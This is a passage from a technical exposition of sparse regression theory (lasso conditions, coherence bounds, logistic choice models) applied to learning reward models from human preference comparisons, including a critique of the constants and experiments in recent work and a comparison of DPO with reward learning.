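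A condition on small groups of columns makes sense because, if a few columns are linearly dependent, splitting them into two groups can give two different sparse explanations of the same data. A dependence that involves very many columns creates no such ambiguity. In the example, the three columns for length, accuracy and completeness are linearly dependent, so δ₃ = 1 (own calculation).

Restricted isometry is a stronger condition than the lasso needs, because it also bounds vᵀΣv from above. Van de Geer and Bühlmann consider features that all have the same correlation ρ with one another. Preference data might roughly fit this pattern if the better answer in a pair tends to be better in every respect. With ρ = 0.5, δ₃ is already 1, and the coherence theorem covers only rewards that depend on a single feature. Yet κ is at least 0.5 however many features there are, so the bound on the coefficient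 error still holds, with a larger constant (own calculation).

### The irrepresentable condition

Accurate coefficients don't guarantee the correct support, as an earlier example showed. In a 2006 paper, Peng Zhao and Bin Yu studied when the lasso finds the correct support and introduced the irrepresentable condition.

The condition follows from the balance described earlier between the penalty λ and each column's inner product with the residuals. Suppose there is no noise and the lasso has found the correct support with the correct signs. Write Σ_SS for the part of the Gram matrix that covers the relevant features, and Σ_jS for the row of entries linking an irrelevant feature j to them. The balance for the relevant features fixes how much the lasso shrinks them:

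θ_S − θ̂_S = (λ/n) Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(θ_S)

The inner product of column j with the residuals that this shrinkage leaves is

λ · Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(θ_S)

The lasso leaves feature j out only if this lies between −λ and λ, so λ cancels. The irrepresentable condition is the strict version of what remains:

|Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(θ_S)| < 1 for every irrelevant feature j

The row Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ contains the coefficients from a regression of feature j on the relevant features. To check the condition, one multiplies each coefficient by the sign of that relevant feature's effect on the reward and adds the results. In the example, regressing length on accuracy and completeness gives a coefficient of 0.707 for each. If people like both accuracy and completeness, the sum is 1.41 and the condition fails. If they like one and dislike the other, the sum is 0 and the condition holds. Basis pursuit failed in the first case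 and succeeded in the second.

Because λ cancels, a smaller penalty can't repair a violation. More pairs can't either, unless they change the correlations.

Van de Geer and Bühlmann show that if the condition holds for all patterns of signs, the lasso selects no irrelevant features in the noiseless case. It keeps every relevant feature only if their coefficients also exceed a threshold proportional to the penalty. If Σ is the identity, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,000 pairs and 2,048 features, then with the penalty that Chen, Donoho and Saunders recommend, the lasso sets every estimate below about 0.12 to zero (own calculation). It would usually drop a feature with a true coefficient of 0.05, even though the features are uncorrelated.

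With noise, their proof also requires the sum to stay below 1 by a margin. If the penalty is twice the noise level λ₀, the sum must stay below 1/3. A larger penalty moves this limit closer to 1 but also raises the threshold that the relevant coefficients must exceed.

The sum can be large even when every correlation is small. In one of van de Geer and Bühlmann's examples, the relevant features are uncorrelated with each other but equally correlated with one irrelevant feature. With 25 relevant features and a correlation of 0.06, the sum is 1.5. If the relevant features all have positive coefficients, the lasso cannot recover the right support. Yet the relevant features together explain only 9% of the irrelevant feature's variance. If all other pairs of features are uncorrelated, κ is at least 0.7, so the coefficient estimates are still good (own calculation).

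Meinshausen and Yu (2008) show in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* that the irrepresentable condition can fail even when all small groups of columns are far from linearly dependent, and that the lasso's coefficients can still converge at a nearly optimal rate in that case. An analyst may then still find the right features by discarding all coefficients below some cut-off, provided that the relevant coefficients are large enough.

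"Incoherence" refers to different conditions in different papers. Meinshausen and Yu use "incoherent design" for their condition on small groups of columns, while *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019) uses "incoherence" for the irrepresentable condition and credits it to Zhao and Yu. Calling a preference dataset "incoherent" is therefore ambiguous unless one states which inequality is meant.

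### Which condition serves which aim

The lasso can predict well on the existing pairs with almost no conditions on the design matrix. Rigollet and Hütter prove that the prediction error is at most 4τ‖θ‖₁ if the columns have bounded length and τ is large enough to control the noise. Two columns can even be identical, because the lasso can put weight on either and predict equally well. However, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pairs, whereas at the faster rate it takes only twice as many.

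The table shows what each aim requires, leaving out constants.

| Aim | Condition on the design matrix | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict reward differences, slow rate | columns of bounded length | ‖θ‖₁σ√(log d/n) |
| Predict reward differences, fast rate | compatibility | sσ² log d/n |
| Estimate the coefficients | restricted eigenvalues | sσ² log d/n |
| Find the support | irrepresentable condition, plus large enough coefficients | none, with high probability |

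*Constraints and Conditions* (2016), a review of these results, matches conditions to aims in the same way. The condition for fast prediction is needed partly because the estimate has to be efficient to compute. Rigollet and Hütter show that penalising the number of non-zero coefficients achieves the fast rate with any design matrix, but computing that estimate may require the search over subsets that the lasso was meant to avoid.

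Van de Geer and Bühlmann work out which conditions imply which. Low mutual coherence implies the irrepresentable condition for all signs. If all correlations are at most μ, the sum in the irrepresentable condition is at most sμ/(1 − (s − 1)μ), which is below 1 exactly when s < (1 + 1/μ)/2 (own calculation). This is the same limit as in the classical theorem. The irrepresentable condition for all signs and the restricted eigenvalue condition each imply compatibility.

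Restricted isometry implies the restricted eigenvalue condition but doesn't guarantee that the lasso recovers the exact support. If the reward depends on s features, restricted isometry with small enough constants ensures that the lasso selects fewer than s irrelevant ones. For a reward that depends on ten features, the lasso could still select up to nine irrelevant ones.

Mutual coherence is the easiest of these to check because it takes only one inner product per pair of columns. Checking the irrepresentable condition requires the true support and signs, which the analyst is trying to find, although the analyst can test a proposed answer for consistency. Restricted eigenvalues and isometry constants involve every possible support of a given size. Theorists therefore often prove that these conditions hold for a random matrix instead of checking them for a particular one.

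### What pairwise coherence costs

With fewer pairs than features, the columns can't all be at right angles, so μ has a minimum. Lloyd Welch derived it in 1974. The matrix ZᵀZ has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to d because each column has length 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it at least d²/n. The same sum equals the total of the squared entries of ZᵀZ, which is at most d + d(d − 1)μ². Therefore

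μ ≥ √((d − n)/(n(d − 1)))

For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, μ is at least 0.030. The classical theorem covers at most 17 non-zero coefficients, even for the best possible design matrix. The entrywise condition covers only one non-zero coefficient, because 1/(32s) is already below 0.030 at s = 2 (own calculation).

Real matrices will be worse. If every entry is an independent coin flip between +1 and −1, the largest of the 50 million correlations is typically about 0.18, and the classical theorem covers three features (own calculation). Rigollet and Hütter prove that such a matrix satisfies the entrywise condition with probability 1 − δ if

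n ≥ 2¹¹s² log(1/δ) + 2¹³s² log d

For three relevant features out of 2,048 and a probability of 95%, that is about 617,000 pairs (own calculation). The rm-static dataset, which Yao and colleagues use to train reward models, has 76,300 pairs.

Random matrices in fact work with far fewer pairs. Rigollet and Hütter note that a coin-flip matrix can satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition once n is of order s log d instead of s² log d. For noiseless recovery, random designs allow s to be of order n/log(d/s). Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, found where the lasso begins to recover the support when the features are independent and normally distributed. The threshold is about

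n = 2s log(d − s)

With 1,000 pairs and 10,000 features, this allows about 50 relevant features, if their coefficients are large enough.

A rough calculation explains the gap. Coherence allows for the worst case, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest possible correlation with all s relevant features and their contributions all have the same sign. In a random matrix, each correlation is about 1/√n with a random sign, so they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √(s/n). The largest sum over the d − s irrelevant features is about √(2 log(d − s)) times as big. Requiring it to be below 1, as the irrepresentable condition does, gives Wainwright's threshold (own calculation).

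Unlike in coin-flip data, some correlations in preference data don't shrink as pairs accumulate, because the Gram matrix approaches that of the population the pairs come from. Van de Geer and Bühlmann show that the restricted eigenvalue condition carries over from the population to the sample when s is small compared with √(n/log d), for normally distributed features whose population Gram matrix has no eigenvalue close to zero.

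Suppose accuracy and completeness are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and people value only accuracy and completeness. The smallest eigenvalue of the population Gram matrix is 0.15, so with enough pairs the lasso's coefficients come close to their true values, including zero for length. But the irrepresentable sum is 1.2, so adding more pairs from this population will not make the lasso reliably set the length coefficient to exactly zero (own calculation).

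## Learning from binary choices instead of reward differences

The lasso results above assume noisy readings of the reward difference, but annotators usually report only which option they prefer. In the random utility model behind Bradley–Terry, such a choice reveals only the sign of

⟨θ, z⟩ + noise

The noise is the difference between the random disturbances to the two rewards, and it follows a logistic distribution.

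### What one bit preserves

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity. With n observations, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(nI), where I is the information per observation. With σ = 1, a full noisy reading provides information of 1/3 about the reward difference. Its sign alone provides p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses the better option. The table compares the two (own calculation).

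| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Information the sign preserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 73% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 31% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2% |

When two options are nearly equal, four choices give about as much information as three direct readings of the reward difference. When one option is better by 5, it takes about 50 choices to match a single reading, because nearly everyone would choose the better option whether the difference were 5 or 6. Using binary choices therefore only multiplies the number of pairs needed by a constant if reward differences stay moderate, but that constant can be enormous if they don't.

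### How noise restores the scale

Perfectly consistent choices can hide which features matter, as well as the scale of θ. Suppose two features always differ by +1 or −1. Then θ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 0.5) produce the same choice in every pair, because the second feature's effect is too small to change the sign of the reward difference. With logistic noise and σ = 1, people with the first reward choose the option favoured by the first feature 73% of the time. With the second reward, they choose it 82% of the time when both features favour it and 62% when the features disagree. With enough pairs, these frequencies reveal the second coefficient (own calculation).

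This only works if the analyst has the right noise model. Under Bradley–Terry, choice probabilities of 73% and 99.9% correspond to reward differences of 1 and 6.9, a ratio of 6.9. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic distribution with a normal one, they correspond to 0.62 and 3.1, a ratio of 5.0 (own calculation). The ratio therefore depends on an assumption about noise that is rarely tested.

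The likelihood has no maximum when there are fewer pairs than features and the feature differences are linearly independent. Some θ then predicts every choice correctly, and multiplying it by ten makes all the observed choices more probable. Adding an ℓ1 penalty or limiting the length of θ solves this problem, but the estimated scale then depends partly on the penalty or limit the analyst chose.

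### One-bit compressed sensing and unknown link functions

Petros Boufounos and Richard Baraniuk studied a similar problem earlier in signal processing. In 2008, they introduced one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a sparse signal from the signs of linear measurements. They fixed the signal's length at 1 because the signs don't depend on it. Yaniv Plan and Roman Vershynin later showed that a convex program can recover the signal's direction from on the order of s log(d/s) signs when the measurement vectors are normally distributed. The example with differences of ±1 shows why some assumption about the measurement vectors is necessary.

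More recent work allows noise without assuming its form. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Index Bandits*, study an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option and observes a payoff y with mean f(⟨θ, x⟩). The function f, called the link function, is increasing but unknown. Let p(x) be the probability density of the features, and define S(x) = −∇ log p(x). Integration by parts then gives

E[y · S(x)] = μθ

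where μ is the average slope of f. The formula holds for any smooth f, so the algorithm can estimate the direction of θ without knowing f.

For independent standard normal features, S(x) is x, and the estimator multiplies each payoff by the features and averages the results. Kang and colleagues also cap extreme values and add an ℓ1 penalty, which soft-thresholds each average. They prove that the distance between the estimate and μθ is at most of order √(s log d/n), and the estimator does not require knowing s.

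The same idea would apply to comparisons if z replaced x and y were +1 or −1 depending on the choice. The scale would remain unknown because μ is unknown. Instead of assuming how people choose, the analyst would need to know the density of the feature differences. A feature that is either present or absent has no density, and for correlated normal features S(z) requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate with fewer pairs than features.

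### The sparse random utility model

Yao and colleagues assume that the link function is known and ask how far sparsity reduces the number of comparisons needed. In their sparse random utility model,

P(x₁ preferred to x₀) = F(⟨θ, z⟩/σ)

where F is a known function with F(t) = 1 − F(−t). The logistic function gives Bradley–Terry and the normal distribution function gives Thurstone–Mosteller. At most s coefficients are non-zero, θ has length at most B, and no feature difference is longer than L. The pairs are fixed, so only the choices are random.

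For each pair, let uᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The ℓ1 estimator solves

minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ log F(⟨θ, uᵢ⟩/σ) + τ‖θ‖₁

over all θ of length at most B. This problem is convex for both models.

The table gives the paper's rates for the prediction error, leaving out constants. A minimax rate is the best worst-case guarantee any estimator can achieve.

| Setting | Condition on the design matrix | Prediction error |
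|---|---|---|
| Minimax, no sparsity | full rank | d/n |
| Minimax, sparse θ | full rank | s log(d/s)/n |
| ℓ1 estimator, slow rate | columns of bounded length | √(s log d/n) |
| ℓ1 estimator, fast rate | restricted eigenvalues | s log d/n |

The ℓ0 estimator achieves the sparse minimax rate, but it requires a search over subsets. With d = 2,048 and s = 5, s log(d/s) is about 30, roughly 68 times smaller than d, so sparsity could reduce the error by that factor if the constants were equal. The ℓ1 estimator's fast rate has log d in place of log(d/s), which only increases the 30 to 38 (own calculation).

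The slow rate improves on d/n only while n is below d²/(s log d), or about 110,000 pairs in this example (own calculation). With more data, the ℓ1 estimator has a worse guarantee than ordinary maximum likelihood, unless the design matrix satisfies the condition for the fast rate.

These rates match those for sparse linear regression. The cost of using choices appears in the constants, which Yao and colleagues treat as fixed.

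### How curvature enters the proof

In linear regression, moving the coefficients from θ to θ + h changes the predictions by Zh, and the squared error penalises changes of the same size equally. With binary choices, the penalty also depends on the probability the model already gives the observed choice. If that probability is 99.9%, raising the reward difference further hardly changes the likelihood, so an error in that direction is almost unpenalised.

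Curvature measures how visible an error is. For the logistic function, the second derivative of −log F(t) is p(1 − p), the same quantity as the information in a choice. Yao and colleagues assume that this second derivative is at least 2γ for every t between −BL/σ and BL/σ, the largest range that the limits on θ and z allow. Write ℓ(θ) for the average negative log-likelihood. Then

ℓ(θ + h) − ℓ(θ) − ⟨∇ℓ(θ), h⟩ ≥ (γ/σ²) hᵀΣh

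This inequality does the work that squared error did in the lasso proof. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) replaces the noise term. It averages n independent terms with mean zero, so with high probability all its entries are at most of order √(log d/n). If τ is twice the largest entry, the error h lies in the same cone as before, and the restricted eigenvalue condition with κ = ½ turns a bound on the prediction error into a bound on the coefficients:

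‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ 256 · (ω²σ²/γ²) · (s log 2d + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ω is the largest slope of log F over the allowed range, which limits how much a single surprising choice can affect the gradient.

### From a small error to the right features

The theorem bounds the error, not the support. As in linear regression, though, the analyst can find the support by discarding small coefficients if the error is small enough. If ‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ ε, no single coefficient is off by more than ε. Every irrelevant feature therefore has an estimated coefficient between −ε and ε. A feature whose true coefficient exceeds 2ε in absolute value has an estimate above ε. Discarding everything up to ε leaves exactly the true support if every non-zero coefficient satisfies

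|θⱼ| > 2ε = 32 · (ωσ/γ) · √((s log 2d + log(1/δ))/n)

This condition is sufficient but pessimistic, because it allows the entire error to fall on one coefficient (own calculation). The analyst also needs to choose the cut-off, which depends on s and σ, and would normally know neither value.

### Testing the constants

For the Bradley–Terry model with B = L = σ = 1, Yao and colleagues give γ = 0.10 and ω = 0.73. With d = 2,048, s = 5 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 6 × 10⁷ pairs for a coefficient error of 0.1, around 800 times as many as rm-static contains. With the 76,300 pairs in rm-static, the bound on the error is 2.8, which is uninformative because two vectors of length at most 1 can never be more than 2 apart (own calculation).

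Thresholding needs less accuracy when the coefficients are larger. Five equal coefficients in a vector of length 1 are each about 0.45, so ε must be below 0.22. Reaching that accuracy still takes about 12 million pairs (own calculation).

The printed proof supports a slightly weaker bound than the theorem's, with log(1/δ) multiplied by s, which raises the number of pairs required from 6.1 × 10⁷ to 7.7 × 10⁷. One step also uses entrywise incoherence to limit the mean square of each column to 2, and the restricted eigenvalue condition alone doesn't imply such a limit. Neither problem affects the rate, provided the columns are bounded.

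A more serious problem is that L = 1 contradicts the eigenvalue assumption. A vector with a single non-zero entry always lies in the cone, so the assumption with κ = ½ forces every diagonal entry of Σ to be at least ½. These entries add up to the average squared length of the feature differences, which must therefore be at least d/2. Hence

L ≥ √(d/2)

which is 32 for d = 2,048. The allowed range for t then runs from −32 to 32. At its ends, the logistic second derivative is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so γ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Because the bound contains 1/γ², it now asks for about 3 × 10³⁴ pairs (own calculation).

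Rescaling the features doesn't solve this. If the analyst shrinks them until L = 1 and keeps B = 1, the curvature is no longer a problem, but the average diagonal entry of Σ is at most 1/2,048, and κ can't exceed that. Even if every column has the same length and κ reaches that limit, the same proof requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs. Each feature then differs so little between options that people choose the better one barely more than half the time (own calculation).

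So the theorem holds for each fixed d, but L and γ can't stay constant as d grows, and the fast rate leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with √d. The assumptions on the Gram matrix, which Yao and colleagues call "mild" in their abstract, may be mild for squared error but are not when combined with a curvature bound that must hold for the most extreme possible pair.

### Using average curvature

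The proof is this pessimistic because it allows for a reward difference as large as B times L, which would require a feature difference of maximum length pointing in exactly the same direction as θ. If the feature difference has 2,048 independent standard normal entries and θ has length 1, the feature difference typically has length 45, but the reward difference is a standard normal variable. It lies between −2 and 2 in about 95% of pairs, and the second derivative there is at least 0.10.

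This helps establish restricted strong convexity, which requires curvature only on average over the pairs and only for nearly sparse errors. To prove it for random features, one can ignore the few pairs with extreme reward differences, use the curvature of the remaining pairs, and show that the Gram matrix of those pairs still has good restricted eigenvalues. Negahban and colleagues proved such a result for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, with random features that rarely take extreme values.

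In the standard normal example, the average curvature is 0.14 in the direction of θ and 0.21 in every perpendicular direction, regardless of d. Using 0.14 in the same argument gives roughly 5 million pairs for a coefficient error of 0.1 (own calculation). That number is still large because proofs of this kind are loose, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

For a fixed set of pairs, one could instead place the eigenvalue condition on a weighted Gram matrix,

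(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

in which pairs with an obvious winner count for little. A dataset can have well-behaved feature differences overall and still fail this condition, if some feature varies only in pairs where everyone agrees.

### Experiments on simulated choices

Yao and colleagues simulated choices from a Bradley–Terry model with 100 features. They picked the relevant features at random, drew their coefficients from a normal distribution and scaled the coefficient vector θ to length 1. Over 20 repetitions, the ℓ1 estimator had a lower prediction error than maximum likelihood. Its advantage grew as θ became sparser and was largest when there were few pairs.

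When they also searched for the best penalty with between 10 and 100,000 pairs, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. The noise level was σ = 0.1, so BL/σ was 100 and the worst-case curvature was about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (own calculation). The estimator clearly doesn't depend on this worst-case curvature in the way the bound does.

These simulations could have tested support recovery, since the experimenters knew which coefficients were non-zero. But the results cover only prediction error.

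### Experiments on language models

In the language model experiments, Yao and colleagues added the ℓ1 penalty to the last layer of a reward model. They used two datasets: rm-static, which has machine-written answers, and SHP, which has human-written ones. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when they trained the whole network.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, ℓ1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, ℓ1 |
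|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

The ℓ1 columns show results for whichever of 13 candidate penalties had the highest average accuracy, which favours the penalised models. To reduce the influence of lucky runs, the paper also fits a smooth curve to all the rm-static results for the two smaller models, which gives an estimated gain of about 0.9 points for each.

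This gain is hard to attribute to a sparse reward. When the whole network is trained, training can make the final activations ten times larger and the last layer's weights ten times smaller. The rewards stay the same but the ℓ1 penalty falls by 90%, without any weight becoming zero.

The experiment with a frozen Llama-3.2-1B is closer to the theory, because its 2,048 features can't change. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3 points, with τ set to 0.5/√n and no further tuning. With 800 pairs, about 4.5% of the coefficients were non-zero on rm-static and 4.2% on SHP. With 3,200 pairs, the shares rose to 7.5% and 7.2%, or about 150 features each.

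With B = L = σ = 1, the theorem's penalty would be about 9.8/√n, roughly 20 times larger than the one used in the experiment (own calculation). The experiment therefore supports using a penalty that shrinks with n, but doesn't test the theorem's constant.

The number of selected features may have risen because more data makes small but real effects detectable. The smaller penalty may also have given irrelevant features nonzero weights. Gradient descent rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so any count of selected features depends on the threshold below which a weight is treated as zero.

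With 800 pairs and 2,048 coefficients, almost any sensible penalty should do better than no penalty. A comparison with ridge regression would have shown whether sparsity itself helped or only shrinkage. Even if ℓ1 clearly did better than ridge, that would not show that it had selected the true features, because nobody knows what those are for these datasets and the experiments measured accuracy only on more pairs from the same source. Whether human preferences are sparse in the basis of a language model's hidden features is a separate question.

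### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

So far, sparsity has been a property of a reward model that developers fit before training the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains the language model on the choices directly. It treats

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

as the reward of an answer y, where π(y) is the probability that the language model gives the answer, π_ref(y) is the probability under the model before training, and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from it.

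Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can destroy sparsity. If the reward and the logarithm of the policy are both linear in the same features of whole answers, DPO and reward learning have the same optimal coefficients, and neither has an advantage. But language models produce answers one token, or piece of text, at a time, which changes what DPO has to learn.

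Their example uses answers with only two tokens, a and then b, and the reward

r(a, b) = β⟨θ, ψ(a)⟩ + βψ₁(a, b)

where ψ(a) contains d features of the first token, only s entries of θ are non-zero, and ψ₁(a, b) is a single feature of the complete answer. A reward model can learn the sparse θ directly. The language model must choose a before it produces b, so it also has to take into account what is likely to follow. Its preference for a, relative to the model before training, must equal

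⟨θ, ψ(a)⟩ + log Σ_b π_ref(b | a) exp(ψ₁(a, b))

up to a constant. The second term can depend on every feature of a, even if θ depends on only a few.

For example, suppose two opening tokens have the same value of ⟨θ, ψ(a)⟩, and a good second token raises ψ₁ from 0 to 1. The original model produces the good token 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after the other. The second term is then 0.93 for the first opening and 0.16 for the other (own calculation). The language model has to learn this difference between the openings, which the reward model does not need to represent.

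To prove a gap between the reward model and DPO, Shi and colleagues fix the coefficients for the second token at their true values and build an example in which θ is sparse but the language model's coefficients for the first token are dense. They apply the results of Yao and colleagues. The reward model's prediction error is of order s log d/n with the ℓ0 estimator and √(s log d/n) with the ℓ1 estimator. For DPO it is at least of order d/n once n is at least of order d², leaving out logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and doesn't directly extend to three or more tokens.

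This proves an advantage for ℓ0 but not for ℓ1. With d = 2,048 and d² (about 4.2 million) pairs, the upper bound for the ℓ1 reward model is about six times the lower bound for DPO, and the ratio grows with n (own calculation). The fast rate would restore the advantage for ℓ1, but it requires a restricted eigenvalue condition and a better treatment of curvature.

Shi and colleagues also compared the two methods on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and safety, starting from the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Reward learning did comparatively better as the number of pairs fell. This is consistent with their argument, but nobody knows how sparse the reward behind those judgements is, so the result can't show that sparsity was the reason. In the frozen Llama experiment, 4.2% to 7.5% of the coefficients were non-zero, which they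 cite as evidence that rewards are sparse. But as with basis pursuit, a sparse ℓ1 estimate isn't evidence that the true reward is sparse.

Despite the gap, the choices contain just as much information when a developer uses DPO. In the two-token example, a developer could fit the sparse reward model, compute the second term from the original language model, and add the two to get the language model's coefficients. The lower bound for DPO must therefore apply to learners that treat those coefficients as an arbitrary dense vector. For DPO to benefit from sparsity, a developer would have to penalise the difference between the coefficients and the part that comes from the original model. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty would shrink the coefficients themselves towards zero, which is the wrong target in this example.

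## Spurious features correlated with the true ones

An ℓ1 penalty can select the wrong features even when annotators make no systematic mistakes. We assume for now that their choices follow the true reward up to noise and that every causal feature has a column in the design matrix, so correlation between features is the only difficulty. Most of the calculations below use noisy reward differences, which allow exact formulas.

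### How much correlation is too much

Suppose the reward depends on s causal features that are uncorrelated with one another. Each has variance 1, and people like all of them, so their coefficients are positive. One spurious feature, say length, has a correlation of ρ with each causal feature. A regression of length on the causal features gives each of them a coefficient of ρ, so the sum in the irrepresentable condition is sρ. The lasso can reliably recover the support only if

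sρ < 1

Together, the causal features explain a share sρ² of the variance in length. That share can't exceed 1, so ρ can be as large as 1/√s. With five causal features, any ρ between 0.2 and 0.447 breaks the condition. At ρ = 0.2, the five features explain only 20% of the variance in length (own calculation).

Correlations of this size are common. *Specification LASSO and a Flexible Characteristics-Based Asset Pricing Model* (2026) reports all 5,151 pairwise correlations among 102 characteristics of companies. Their average is close to zero and the 95th percentile is 0.19. If six uncorrelated characteristics mattered, an irrelevant one with a correlation of 0.19 with each would already bring the sum to 1.14 (own calculation). The paper warns that small pairwise correlations don't establish that the irrepresentable condition holds.

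The limit on ρ also depends on the signs of the coefficients. If people dislike one of the five causal features, its contribution cancels one of the others, so the sum falls to 3ρ and the limit rises to 0.33. If they dislike two, the sum is ρ and the condition always holds.

Correlations among the causal features also change the threshold. If every pair of causal features has a correlation of r, the sum becomes

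sρ / (1 + (s − 1)r)

A positive r lowers the sum. If r equals ρ, the sum is below 1 for every ρ below 1 (own calculation). The lasso is therefore most at risk from a feature that correlates with the causal ones more strongly than they correlate with each other. Length would be such a feature if accuracy, completeness and clear reasoning each made answers longer but were uncorrelated with each other.

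A negative r raises the sum. Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, constructs examples with an odd number of causal features in which no combination of signs satisfies the condition. For instance, if three causal features each correlate at −0.4 with each other and at 0.22 with length, the sum is 3.3 in absolute value when all three coefficients have the same sign and 1.1 otherwise (own calculation).

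With binary choices, the Gram matrix weighted by p(1 − p) replaces Σ. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the threshold for small penalties is still sρ = 1, because the weights p(1 − p) depend only on the causal features, and reweighting pairs by those features doesn't change the regression of length on them (own calculation).

### Why more pairs don't help the lasso

Take five causal features with true coefficients of 1, and let ρ be 0.4, so that sρ is 2. The irrepresentable condition fails, so length enters the model. With τ = λ/n, the penalty per pair, its coefficient in the absence of noise is

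τ(sρ − 1)/(1 − sρ²) = 5τ

The table shows the average result with 2,048 features in total, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty that Chen, Donoho and Saunders recommend. It ignores chance correlations with the other features (own calculation).

| Pairs | Each causal coefficient (true value 1) | Length coefficient (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
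| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

More comparison pairs allow a smaller penalty, which makes the coefficients more accurate. But the length coefficient shrinks at the same rate as its sampling error, so length stays in the model.

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove this in general for a fixed number of features. If the irrepresentable condition holds with some margin, the probability that the lasso finds the right signs approaches 1 as the number of pairs grows. If the condition fails, the probability doesn't approach 1, even if the analyst chooses the penalty after seeing the data. In the example with just these six features, noise pushes the coefficient on length up half the time, and then every penalty that keeps the five causal features also lets length in. Even an analyst who knew the right answer and picked the best λ for each dataset would therefore fail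 in half of them, however many pairs each contained (own calculation).

Later work has not weakened this result. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the condition as sufficient and essentially necessary for the lasso to select only relevant variables. *Bayesian Recovery for Probabilistic Coalition Structures* (2026) studies matrices in which some columns nearly duplicate others, and shows that orthogonal matching pursuit fails to recover the support in this setting, as does the lasso at any penalty.

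In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in direct preference optimisation that they call leakage. Spurious features correlate with the features people care about, so they also partly predict people's choices. According to the paper, more comparisons from the same distribution don't remove the model's reliance on spurious features.

If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, and no feature is an exact linear combination of others, the expected loss has a single minimum at the true coefficients, where every spurious coefficient is zero, however strong the correlations. Under these assumptions, correlation alone doesn't cause reliance on spurious features when data are unlimited. That reliance can persist if a penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, if training stops early, or if the choices depart from the model.

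### When the sparsest fit is right and ℓ1 is wrong

In the earlier example with two pairs, basis pursuit selected length alone instead of accuracy and completeness, and a search for the sparsest fit would do the same. The two methods give different results in the next example, which has four pairs, two causal features and three spurious ones. Every feature's column has Euclidean norm 1.

| Pair | Accuracy | Completeness | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Reward difference |
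|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.529 | −0.265 | −0.265 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.458 | −0.458 | 0 |

The true coefficients are 1 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and 0 for the rest. In pairs 3 and 4, the spurious features point in three directions at 120° to one another. Giving weight to any one or two of them would predict a reward difference where there is none. So no other combination of one or two features fits all four pairs, and the true coefficients are the unique sparsest fit.

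With equal weights, the three spurious features cancel in pairs 3 and 4. In pairs 1 and 2, the features add up to 1.8, so a weight of 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 on each reproduces both reward differences. This fit has an ℓ1 norm of 1.67, compared with 2 for the true weights. Basis pursuit therefore selects all three spurious features and neither causal one (own calculation).

In this example, the sparsity assumption is correct but the ℓ1 relaxation fails, so a better algorithm could find the true features from the same four pairs. In the earlier example, the sparsity assumption itself caused the error, so a better algorithm would have given the same result. An analyst who sees a suspicious feature in a lasso fit can't tell from the fit alone which of these has happened, but comparing the fit with the best subset would help.

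### How a low error hides the mistake

Suppose the truth is (1, 0) for accuracy and length, and the estimate is (0.5, 0.5). Both feature differences have variance 1 and a correlation of r. The mean squared error in the predicted reward differences is

0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × r = 0.5(1 − r)

At r = 0.98, this is 0.01. If the correlation drops to zero, it rises to 0.5, fifty times as large, although neither the true reward function nor the estimate has changed. For normally distributed differences, the estimate ranks 97% of pairs correctly at r = 0.98 and 75% at r = 0 (own calculation).

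The problem would be hard to detect by testing on held-out pairs. With Bradley–Terry choices and σ = 1, the true reward improves the average log-likelihood by only about 0.001 per pair, a difference that would take roughly 8,000 held-out pairs to reach two standard errors (own calculation). An analyst also doesn't have the true reward to compare with, so a small shortfall would look like ordinary noise.

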